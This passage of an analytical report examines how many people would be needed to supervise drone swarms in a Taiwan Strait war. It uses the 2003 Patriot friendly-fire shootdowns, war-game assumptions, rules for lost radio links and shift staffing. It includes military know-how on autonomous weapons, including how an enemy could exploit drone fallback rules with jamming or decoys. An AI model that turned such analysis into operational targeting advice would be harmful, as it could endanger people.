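At the usual combat ratio of 1:3, Taiwan would need as many people as if each one flew a drone alone. Even with 25-drone swarms, it would need 1,260 people at a time, made up of 420 operators and 840 planners and navigators. These figures are rough, because one-way attack boats may need different crews from quadcopters that return for more bombs. They also leave out relief shifts and any repair or transport workers outside the mission crew.

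Supervising drones is also easier for the Ukrainian crews than it would be for a swarm commander in the Strait. They attack fixed positions with a few drones at a time, on a front where most of what moves is military. The published accounts come mainly from companies and their satisfied customers, so failed missions are probably underreported. Ukraine provides good evidence about how drone crews are staffed in combat, but its swarms are too small to show whether anyone could supervise fifty drones.

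### Patriot and its automatic mode

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. A computer works out what each object is from its speed, height and path. It also sends a coded radio signal, known as "identification friend or foe" or IFF, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The crew in the control station sees the computer's results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

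Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of its operators after the 2003 shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that a contractor's engineer told him the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where there are many more things to mistake for a missile.

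Hawley's early work suggested that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army told crews not to use the mode when the system was fielded in 1984. Crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. The mode impressed the Army. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on it, but he could not persuade the people responsible for the system and its training.

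In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Both shootdowns began when the system classified a friendly aircraft, or something near one, as a missile.

### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply. The crew, who had about one minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

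The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an inquiry that found many contributing faults. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft's IFF equipment had probably lost power without a cockpit warning. A second, unencrypted IFF code might still have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not received the code.

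The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed if they had seen that picture.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The board found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

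American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation blamed the IFF failure for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes.

Under the working test, the crew could see that the system had classified the track as a threat, and they could have held their fire, but they had no independent way to check the classification. Extra time helps only if the operator can do something useful with it. This crew had about a minute to decide on a single target, roughly four times the 15 seconds allowed in the queueing examples, and still made the wrong decision.

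### The American F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. This prevented a launch while leaving the system in automatic mode. Hawley points out that the second shootdown happened under this arrangement.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and its command centre also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary as finding that the matching reports had made all three crews "increasingly confident".

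The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire by itself. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Two missiles destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

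According to The Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which suggests a deliberate shot. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which quotes the summary more closely, reports that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", the missiles were launched, and the soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This wording fits Hawley's explanation better.

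There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. After launch, the interceptor searched for its target with its own radar and found White's jet. The crews may never have known they were firing at an aircraft.

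Some crews had already seen false tracks. In a report reposted by the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with a Patriot battery, described operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real. But on 2 April, the second battery's report seemed to confirm the first. If interference between the radars caused the false track, the two reports were not independent, and their agreement should have added little confidence that the track was real, as with the twenty identical drones in the earlier example.

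An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. White's father said the missiles reached the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, which left the director very little time to realise they had launched, doubt the track and stop them. A Central Command spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

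A swarm display could lead a commander into the same kind of mistake the director made. Suppose a commander pauses an attack by thirty boats to check a doubtful target, but the software keeps the attack order active. The commander later presses "resume" to move the boats out of a shipping lane, and they attack. Someone directing several groups, some that need approval to attack and some that attack unless stopped, would have to remember which rule applied to each.

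### Nine missiles and two aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending. The system engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The panel added that the missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

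Patriot's success rate depends on which missiles are counted. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information objected to the Army's claim of a perfect record, since its own report listed 23 Iraqi launches and only nine intercepts. Part of the gap was intentional, as a military spokeswoman told Arms Control Today for *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriot had not fired at six missiles because of where they were going to land. Still, there was reason to check the Army's claims, because in 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, and a congressional panel later put the number at no more than four out of 47.

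The error rate also depends on which incidents are counted. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements, or 25 per cent. But in the third, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet, and the battery did not fire. Without that incident, Patriot engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of its engagements were mistakes.

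This happened even though mistakes were extremely rare per flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriot engaged. The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,500 sorties. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy targets, a system can correctly identify almost all of them and still make a large share of its attacks on friendly aircraft.

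The same arithmetic applies to ships. Suppose a swarm in the Strait encounters 1,000 civilian vessels and 50 landing craft. Its software recognises every landing craft but mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vessels for landing craft. It would propose 60 attacks, ten of them on civilian vessels. With only 100 civilian vessels present, it would propose 51 attacks, one of them on a civilian vessel. Testing the software on a range with few civilian vessels would therefore make its proposals look much more trustworthy than they would be in a crowded sea.

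None of this shows that Patriot would have done better without automation. Hawley accepts that a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once needs a highly automatic system, and that operators who trust it too little could be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, the attacks were light and many friendly aircraft were flying.

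### What the Army changed

The first effective remedy was to stop Patriot from firing. After Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force required its own approval for every shot, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval, so this rule took Patriot out of the fight, as Hawley puts it. No more ballistic missiles came. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

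The British changes dealt mainly with aircraft. Every crew was to confirm after take-off that its IFF worked, and the Tornado was to get a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications.

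Hawley thinks the changes to training fell short. Courses did not get much longer, and the Army kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of later software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, the Army Research Laboratory had recommended that the Army reconsider how the automation left operators in control and how much expertise they needed.

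*Machine Failing* is more doubtful that better crews would have prevented the shootdowns, because they had so little time and information to decide whether to overrule the system. It traces the accidents to a development process in which operators tried the software only when it was too late to redesign it. Tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it in training. The Tornado shootdown supports this view, since even an excellent crew would have had no air picture to consult. But the British board also found that the crew's training to fire early had contributed, so design was only part of the problem.

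Current plans for swarms leave little time for either remedy. Swarm Forge allows 90 days to ready a swarm, and the Drone Dominance Program's second competition allows about three days to train operators. That may be enough training to fly the drones, but learning when to distrust them takes experience with their mistakes, and a new system has not been used long enough for those mistakes to appear.

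### From one Patriot battery to a swarm

In the Patriot cases, supervision failed even though each crew was dealing with only one system and one supposed missile. The cases therefore cannot show how supervision changes as the number of vehicles grows. A planner who finds that a commander can keep up with 50 drones would still need to check whether the commander can recognise when any of them has the wrong target.

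Time pressure would differ too. The Patriot crews believed that a missile was seconds away from killing them or the troops nearby, and waiting seemed more dangerous than firing. A commander attacking an invasion fleet could often let a drone circle while checking a doubtful ship, though the drone would use fuel and be more exposed to the ship's guns. The commander could not wait this way if the attack depended on all the drones arriving together.

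Boredom would carry over more directly. When Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory for help after the shootdowns, he described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people do this kind of work very badly, and that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. American rules had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, developers and users considered the requirement met even if someone did little more than sit at the controls.

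## What war games and planning studies imply about staffing and lost communications

In the Strait, jamming could cut a swarm commander off from the drones for most of an attack, whereas the Patriot crews could communicate with their launchers. The fighting could also go on for weeks. Think tanks and armed forces have gamed and simulated such a war mainly to learn what drones could do to the other side. Their assumptions about operators still matter, because a staffing plan based on the results also depends on those assumptions.

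### What the studies assume about operators

*Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew on drone sales data, three recent wars and a tabletop exercise, in which participants talked through a conflict to develop new ways of using drones. O'Donnell (2024) reports in *How underwater drones could shape a potential Taiwan-China conflict* that the exercise pointed towards more autonomy. Even so, CNAS expected most American drones to be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous, and urged the Pentagon to train large numbers of pilots. The report's summary gives no operator-to-drone ratio or measure of workload. A tabletop exercise would be a poor way to find either, because a player can send out 500 drones without anyone having to control them.

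An earlier war game, which the American research institute RAND played with the US Air Force in 2020, suggested that swarms of cheap, networked drones could be decisive against an invasion, according to Taiwan News. The War Zone reports that the drones that did especially well in RAND's modelling could operate as fully autonomous swarms and share data over a mesh network. Such swarms need no operator, so the result is not evidence that one operator can supervise many drones. They may also be some way off. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the components exist but have not yet been combined.

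In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) adapt an American idea from Admiral Paparo into a plan for Taiwan to defend itself with tens of thousands of drones. They assume that Chinese forces will jam radio and satellite positioning, and they choose weapons that can work without either. In their most detailed calculation, a raid by 100 one-way attack drones and 50 cruise missiles would damage about ten ships, but the drones would hit only two or three of them. China has more than 140 major warships, so Taiwan would need many such raids. They call for demanding training but do not estimate how many operators the raids would take or how many drones each operator would direct.

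The Chinese blockade simulation addressed a naval-style problem of controlling an area for a long time, which makes staffing more important than in a single raid. The journalist Chen (2024), in *Drone-only strategy for both defence and blockade of Taiwan*, attributes the simulation to engineers in the Chinese military's unit 92116, who published it in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*. Portfolio's account mentions neither operators nor radio links, so a planner cannot convert the number of drones needed to control the island into a number of people.

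| Study | Operators | Workload | Radio links |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and US Air Force, 2020 | Assumed away, with swarms that can act alone | None reported | Assumed: drones share data over a mesh network |
| CNAS, 2024 | Assumed: many trained pilots | No figure in the summary | Assumed contested, at least for small attack drones |
| Chinese blockade simulation, 2024 | Not mentioned by Portfolio | Not mentioned by Portfolio | Not mentioned by Portfolio |
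| Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026 | Assumed trained, not counted | Ignored | Assumed jammed |

As far as the public record shows, none of the four modelled a person at a console.

### A plan built for jamming

Under the hellscape plan, operators do more as the invasion fleet gets closer. In the outer layer, 80 to 40 kilometres from Taiwan, the defenders need to know only the fleet's rough position and heading. Attack boats follow planned routes and use their own cameras and radars to find targets inside designated "kill boxes". Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that the drones will not pick out the most valuable ships. They prefer "unrestricted strikes on any ship approaching Taiwan" to a plan that depends on long-range communications.

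According to a note in the study, most Ukrainian drones with automatic terminal guidance use cameras and image recognition, but Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt that this would work at sea. They propose small radars that would lock on to any ship, military or civilian. If one in ten ships inside the box were civilian and the drones selected targets at random, about one hit in ten would be on a civilian ship, and adding operators on shore would not change that.

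Between 40 and 5 kilometres from the coast, mines would slow the landing craft while salvos of 15 to 20 drones attacked them from several directions. The study does not specify who would give the orders, but one commander per salvo would mean a ratio of up to 1:20.

In the last 5 kilometres, the defenders can see the landing craft, which would arrive in waves of about 20 and take some ten minutes to reach the beach. An operator would choose each target, which requires many operators, and the drone would fly on to it even if the link failed. If the defence sends three small drones at each craft and an operator spends three minutes on each drone, one operator can fly three drones before the wave lands, so the 60 drones need 20 operators. The plan thus combines human judgement and few drones per operator near the beach with almost no supervision and very many drones per operator far out at sea.

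### A link failure, step by step

Satellites could connect a commander to drones beyond the horizon, but Chinese researchers have studied how to block those links. OODA Loop's *China simulated a Starlink blockade over Taiwan* describes a simulation by Zhejiang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology in which 1,000 to 2,000 drones with jammers cut off the Starlink satellite internet service across the island. TechRadar's *Can Starlink be blocked?* notes that such an operation would be hard to sustain. However, even a brief outage could be enough to make a swarm commander lose track of an attack.

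In a hypothetical case, a commander at 02:00 orders thirty attack boats to search a defined area of sea and attack any landing craft they find there before 03:00. While the communications link works, the commander can see each proposed attack and call it off.

At 02:20 jamming cuts the link and the map freezes, as it did during the network failures at OFFSET. The commander cannot tell whether the enemy has jammed the boats or sunk them. The boats receive no messages, and their software cannot detect whether the cause is jamming, a lack of new orders, or the commander's death in an air strike. A common solution is to send a regular signal that confirms the link is working and to limit how long it may be missing. With a 30-second limit, a boat at 30 knots travels almost 500 metres before it treats the link as lost. A much shorter limit would make the boats react to every brief gap.

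The boats then follow a rule that someone set before launch. Depending on the rule, they return to base, loiter in a holding area, or continue under the authority they received at 02:00. The table shows whether any attack after 02:20 would meet the four conditions for meaningful supervision.

| Condition | Return | Loiter | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees what is about to happen | Knows only the planned route home | Knows only the planned holding area | No |
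| Understands it well enough to judge | No attack to judge | Not until the link returns | Only as far as the picture at 02:20 still holds |
| Has time to decide | No attack to decide on | Yes, if the link returns before the fuel runs out | Only before the link failed |
| Can stop it | The rule has already stopped it | The rule has paused it | No, though it ends at 03:00 |

Returning prevents unsupervised attacks, but it gives up the mission, and a one-way drone may not have enough fuel to get home. Loitering is the only choice that can restore all four conditions. But when the jamming stops, thirty boats may report targets at once and create the kind of approval queue described earlier. The commander would also have to work out which boats had survived and what had changed since 02:20.

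A swarm that continues its attack after losing communications keeps up the pressure on the fleet, but the commander can no longer see the attack or end it early. More capable drones would not solve either problem. Spider's Web's *Rój dronów ma myśleć. Nie trzeba będzie sterować każdym dronem z osobna* describes two DARPA initiatives, one to let robots process information on board without a constant connection and another to let groups of robots divide tasks among themselves. If a drone is lost, the others should be able to change the plan without detailed instructions. This would make the swarm better at carrying out its order, even if the commander by then wanted to cancel it.

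Links can also fail in one direction or lose only part of their capacity. A stop order is a few bytes long and can get through when video cannot, so designers could let a commander stop an attack that he or she can no longer see. The commander would have to give the order without seeing what the drones were doing, and would probably stop the whole swarm.

An enemy could exploit each rule. Chinese forces could use a jammer to send home boats programmed to return, shoot at boats that loitered, or place decoys in front of boats that continued. They would have good reason to find out which rule the boats followed. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) reports that Chinese military researchers examine American defence publications for weaknesses in drone development.

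### Authority given in advance

The case for letting the boats continue is that the commander has already exercised control by limiting the area, time and type of target. Navies have long used mines in a similar way. A crew decides where to lay a minefield and what kind of ship should set it off, and nobody approves each explosion. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, compared uncrewed attack vessels to "fast mines" or "slow torpedoes" in The Maritime Executive's *Study*.

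The commander may also judge better when setting limits in advance, with time to consult lawyers, intelligence officers and shipping records, than when approving attacks with perhaps 15 seconds for each. The limits can also be strict. During a landing, few ships would enter a box full of warships under fire by accident, so "any large ship in this box before three o'clock" might describe the invasion fleet fairly accurately. The Pentagon's directive allows this kind of control.

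The reply is that ships can enter the box after the commander last looks at it. At 15 knots a ship covers about 28 kilometres in an hour, so an order that is valid for an hour can apply to ships that were up to 28 kilometres outside the box at the last look. Cutting the period to ten minutes reduces the distance to less than 5 kilometres, but only if the ten minutes start at the last look. An attack boat at 30 knots takes almost an hour and a half to travel 80 kilometres, so a limit that began when the boat reached the box would leave out most of the time in which other ships could enter.

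Instructions about which types of ship to attack can also go out of date. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to requisition civilian ships to carry troops and supplies, but these would be easy targets until Chinese troops had secured a beachhead, so in the first hours nearly every ship in the box might be military. Two weeks later, the same box might contain a ferry full of soldiers, another taking wounded people home and a freighter with a dead engine. A ferry carrying troops into battle can be a legitimate target, so drones could not choose targets by ship type alone, even if they recognised every type perfectly. Work also imagined uncrewed vessels attacking merchant ships in Chinese ports, where the mixture of ships would be a problem from the first day.

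Confining drones to a geographic box and setting a deadline for their attacks can't ensure that they spare people who have surrendered. Suppose the first drone in a salvo cripples a landing craft and its crew raises a white flag. The law of war now protects the crew, but the craft looks the same as before on the next drone's radar. The drone could still attack because the target is a landing craft inside the box and the deadline hasn't passed. A commander with live video and a working link might stop the second attack.

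Supporters of advance authority can point out that operators often cannot recall a cruise missile either. Full supervision until impact has therefore never been the rule for every weapon. But a cruise missile covers 80 kilometres in about six minutes, so the scene has less time to change than it does when a boat spends an hour searching for its own target.

The 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines suggests a compromise. It prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. The convention does not settle the law for drones, but their authority to attack could similarly expire a set time after they lose contact. Authorizing attacks in advance gives humans real control over where and when force may be used. Once contact is lost, however, that authority fails the working test for any attack on a target the commander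 has not already judged, and it becomes harder to defend the longer it has been since a person last looked.

### Staffing a thousand drones

A high ratio saves the most people when drones must stay airborne day and night, as they would in a blockade or a long search. Suppose a force keeps 1,000 drones in the air around the clock. It needs 50 operator seats at a ratio of 1:20 and 10 at 1:100. If each person spends seven hours a day in a seat, filling one seat for 24 hours takes about 3.4 people. The inputs below are illustrative, and each row adds to the one above.

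| What the sum includes | People at 1:20 | People at 1:100 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats to fill at any moment | 50 | 10 |
| Seven hours a day per person | 171 | 34 |
| One day off a week | 200 | 40 |
| A 15-minute overlap at each handover | 207 | 41 |
| Spare people to cover losses of 1 per cent a day for 30 days | 280 | 56 |

The last row assumes that no replacements arrive. At that rate, about a quarter of the operators would be lost after a month, so the force would need to start with 280 people to have 207 left.

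Launch and repair crews would add to this number. The Northrop team at OFFSET had about 13 vehicles for each member of its whole crew. At that rate, 1,000 drones would need 77 people at a time, or about 264 to work around the clock in seven-hour shifts with no days off. Most of them would not be operators, so moving from one operator per 20 drones to one per 100 would reduce the total only a little. If each drone could fly for two hours, the crews would also have to launch 500 an hour to keep 1,000 in the air.

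The calculation fits the hellscape plan less well because that plan sends out one-way drones in bursts, so a planner would have to count seats at the busiest moment. Ten simultaneous salvos of 20 drones need ten commanders at 1:20. An hour later those commanders may have nothing to do, but they still have to be awake and at their posts when the next wave of ships arrives.

### Losses, handovers and fatigue

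Drone operators would be targets. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Chinese aircraft and drones to search for drone crews, and estimate that China could send at least 100 fighter flights every two hours to look for launchers across Taiwan. They recommend that the crews spread out, hide and use decoys. American operators at nearby bases might not be much safer, since CNAS (2025) judged the United States unprepared to defend its forces against drones.

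Losing a commander is more serious when each one supervises more drones. If 50 commanders share 1,000 drones and one dies, 2 per cent of the drones lose their commander, and the other 49 commanders take on an average of less than half a drone each. If only ten commanders share them, one death affects 10 per cent of the drones, and the remaining nine must each take on about 11 more without a briefing, possibly in the middle of an attack.

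Operators far from their drones would be safer from air strikes but more dependent on communications. UNITED24 Media reports that in a recent American exercise, operators in Colorado controlled drones attacking simulated targets in Florida, using a system that included mobile phone networks. China would attack such networks early in a war over Taiwan. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect an invasion to begin with attacks on satellites, digital networks and navigation signals, before China fires any missiles.

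Even without losses, seven-hour shifts would mean that the 1,000 drones change hands about 3,400 times a day at either ratio. This would take 171 conversations at 1:20 and 34 at 1:100. In a 15-minute handover, a commander with 20 drones could spend 45 seconds on each, while one with 100 would have nine seconds. Describing the drones in five groups would allow three minutes per group, but a summary could leave out a problem with a single drone, such as a boat's faulty camera.

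At a shift change, the outgoing commander would most need to tell the next one which drones may attack and until when. Suppose ten boats have been out of contact for 40 minutes and still have authority to attack for another 20. The next commander may think they are lost and guide a rescue ship through the area, where the boats could attack it. A display should therefore keep showing how much longer drones that are out of contact have authority to attack. Staggered shifts would keep neighbouring commanders from all changing at once.

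The seven-hour day is also optimistic for a long campaign. In principle it leaves time for eight hours of sleep, but operators would also have to move to avoid attack, help with repairs and get through air raids. People who sleep too little for many nights in a row become steadily worse at paying attention and often do not notice how much worse, so they may misjudge how many drones they can still handle. If tired operators could control drones for only five hours a day, the number of people needed in the second row of the table would rise from 171 to 240 at 1:20, and from 34 to 48 at 1:100. A force short of people might raise the ratio instead, giving its most tired commanders more drones.

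### Training the operators

Taiwan has begun to train more drone operators, but mostly as pilots rather than swarm commanders. The defence ministry has opened a dedicated centre in Tainan, where, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell, teaching concentrates on the basic operation of small drones. They also say the military has chronic staff shortages, uneven training standards and no clear doctrine for fighting with drones. They propose regular "Drone Labs", in which career soldiers, conscripts and engineers would try out tactics together. Commanding a swarm would require practice in choosing tactics, setting limits on attacks and recovering after a link failure.

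American preparations are also incomplete. CNAS recommended in 2024 that large numbers of drone pilots train alongside crewed aircraft, ships and ground units, but the Pentagon is still working out the career fields for robotics. Until it defines those jobs, it cannot say how long training should take. Spider's Web reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request included almost $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from about $226 million, but warns that an army can buy technology faster than it learns to use it.

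Taiwan may also find it politically difficult to recruit enough people. Wes Hutto, who teaches strategy at a US Air Force school, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that the hellscape plan would need so many people that it could give the armed forces a dangerous amount of power in a country where people still remember martial law. Having each operator control more drones would weaken this objection slightly, because Taiwan would need fewer operators. But it would not reduce the number of people needed for trenches, air defences and launch crews, who make up most of the force Hutto has in mind.

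Good training would have to include failures. An instructor could cut the link halfway through an attack, change the ships in the box, and restore the link ten minutes later with thirty reports waiting. The instructor could then count how many outdated attacks the commander stopped, and repeat the exercise at the end of a week of night shifts. Results from such tests at 1:20 and 1:100 would give planners a staffing figure based on how well people supervise, which none of the four studies contains.
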